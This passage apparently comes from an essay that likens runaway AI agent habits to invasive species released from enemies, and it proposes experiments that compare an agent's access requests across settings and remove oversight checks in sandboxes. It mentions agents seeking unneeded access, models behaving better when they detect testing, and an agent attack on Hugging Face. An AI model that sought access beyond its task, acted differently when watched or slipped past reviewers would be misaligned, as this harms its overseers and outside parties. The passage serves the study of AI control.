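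Even if lost checks contribute to runaway AI habits, knowing that a particular habit has lost a check may not help us much in predicting whether it will run away. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 habits run away, and that 16 of those 20 have lost an important check. If 70% of the 980 harmless habits have also lost one, then 702 habits have lost a check and only 16 of them, or 2.3%, run away, which is barely above the 2% rate among all habits. If only 10% of the harmless habits had lost a check, the figure would be 14%. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI, and we can't substitute the share of introduced plants or vertebrates that become invasive.

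People can also disagree about which feature an analogy is meant to compare. Müller and his colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI had always been under human control. Müller and his colleagues replied that their point was that people knew the possible routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have restricted them. Boudry then doubted that anyone had known all the routes. Neither reading gives a probability that AI will escape control.

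Müller and colleagues argue against waiting, citing the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that caution can also cause harm, and that opposition to nuclear energy led to deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. The analogy with invasive species can't settle this disagreement because it includes no estimate of the harm a restriction on AI would cause or prevent.

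The comparison can still suggest what to measure. Ecologists learned to compare a species in its native and introduced ranges, to include species that never became pests, and to remove enemies experimentally instead of inferring their effects from surveys. Researchers could adapt each of these methods to AI heuristics.

### Testing the same habit in two settings

Researchers could copy the comparison between native and introduced ranges by running the same version of an agent on matching tasks in its training environment and in an office. They would record how often it asks for access, how many requests fail and how many further requests each success leads to.

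The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers. Each success leads to three more requests, so the number of further successes is three times the share of requests that pass. In each pair, the training number comes before the arrow and the office number after it.

| Result | Requests per 100 tasks | Share refused | Further successes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check is lost and the habit runs away | 20 → 20 | 90% → 40% | 0.3 → 1.8 |
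| A check is weaker but still holds | 20 → 20 | 90% → 70% | 0.3 → 0.9 |
| The office adds enemies | 20 → 20 | 60% → 90% | 1.2 → 0.3 |
| The habit itself changes | 20 → 60 | 90% → 90% | 0.3 → 0.3 |

Enemy release predicts that the agent will ask as often as before but be refused less often. If refusals increase in the office, the theory is wrong about the direction of the change for that habit. If the agent only asks more often, the cause is the agent's behaviour or the tasks, not a lost check.

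Researchers should choose the habits before they see any results, and include some that have caused no trouble, such as adding unnecessary comments to code. If the harmless habits have lost as many checks as the troublesome ones, the loss doesn't explain the trouble. Recording how the office treats requests from human staff would also help because, like a community survey, it would show whether the AI faces weaker checks than the staff do.

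If the training environment erases everything after each task, a success in one task can't affect the next. Researchers should therefore list the reset as a check, and also run some longer tasks without it. A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave better in the test than at work. Records from ordinary use would help reveal this, if the office keeps them.

### Removing one check in a sandbox

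Comparing two settings cannot prove that a particular check caused the difference between them. To test that, researchers could build *sandboxes*, isolated copies of an office with invented staff and data. They would randomly assign some copies to keep all their checks and others to lose one, such as the person who reviews access requests.

As with caged plants, the best design would remove the check in both settings. Suppose removing the reviewer raises unnecessary approvals from 2 to 12 per 100 tasks in the training environment, but only from 11 to 12 in the copy of the office. That would mean the office's reviewer was preventing very few of them, as enemy release predicts. A rise from 2 to 12 in both places would mean the office had an equally good check.

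Removing checks one at a time can mislead if they back each other up. When researchers sprayed *Clidemia* shrubs in Costa Rica with both fungicide and insecticide, survival rose by more than the two separate effects combined. Likewise, if a reviewer and an auditor catch the same requests, an office may seem safe when only one of them is removed. Researchers would therefore have to remove pairs of checks too, which for six checks adds 15 pairs to the six single removals.

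AI researchers have an advantage over ecologists here, because they can start each trial with an identical copy of the agent. They would need about 1,140 trials of each kind to reliably distinguish harm in 2% of trials from harm in 4%. That would be a huge field experiment for ecologists, but OpenAI has launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test.

That test also ended in the attack on Hugging Face. A first trial should therefore use a simple habit, fake credentials and computers with no internet connection, and stop automatically once approvals pass a fixed number.

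The sandbox should also simulate the managers who give a successful agent more work, since they may make a habit multiply. They could expand the role of any agent that finishes more tasks than competing agents. Researchers could then repeat the trial with the agent's role fixed and see whether approvals still grow.
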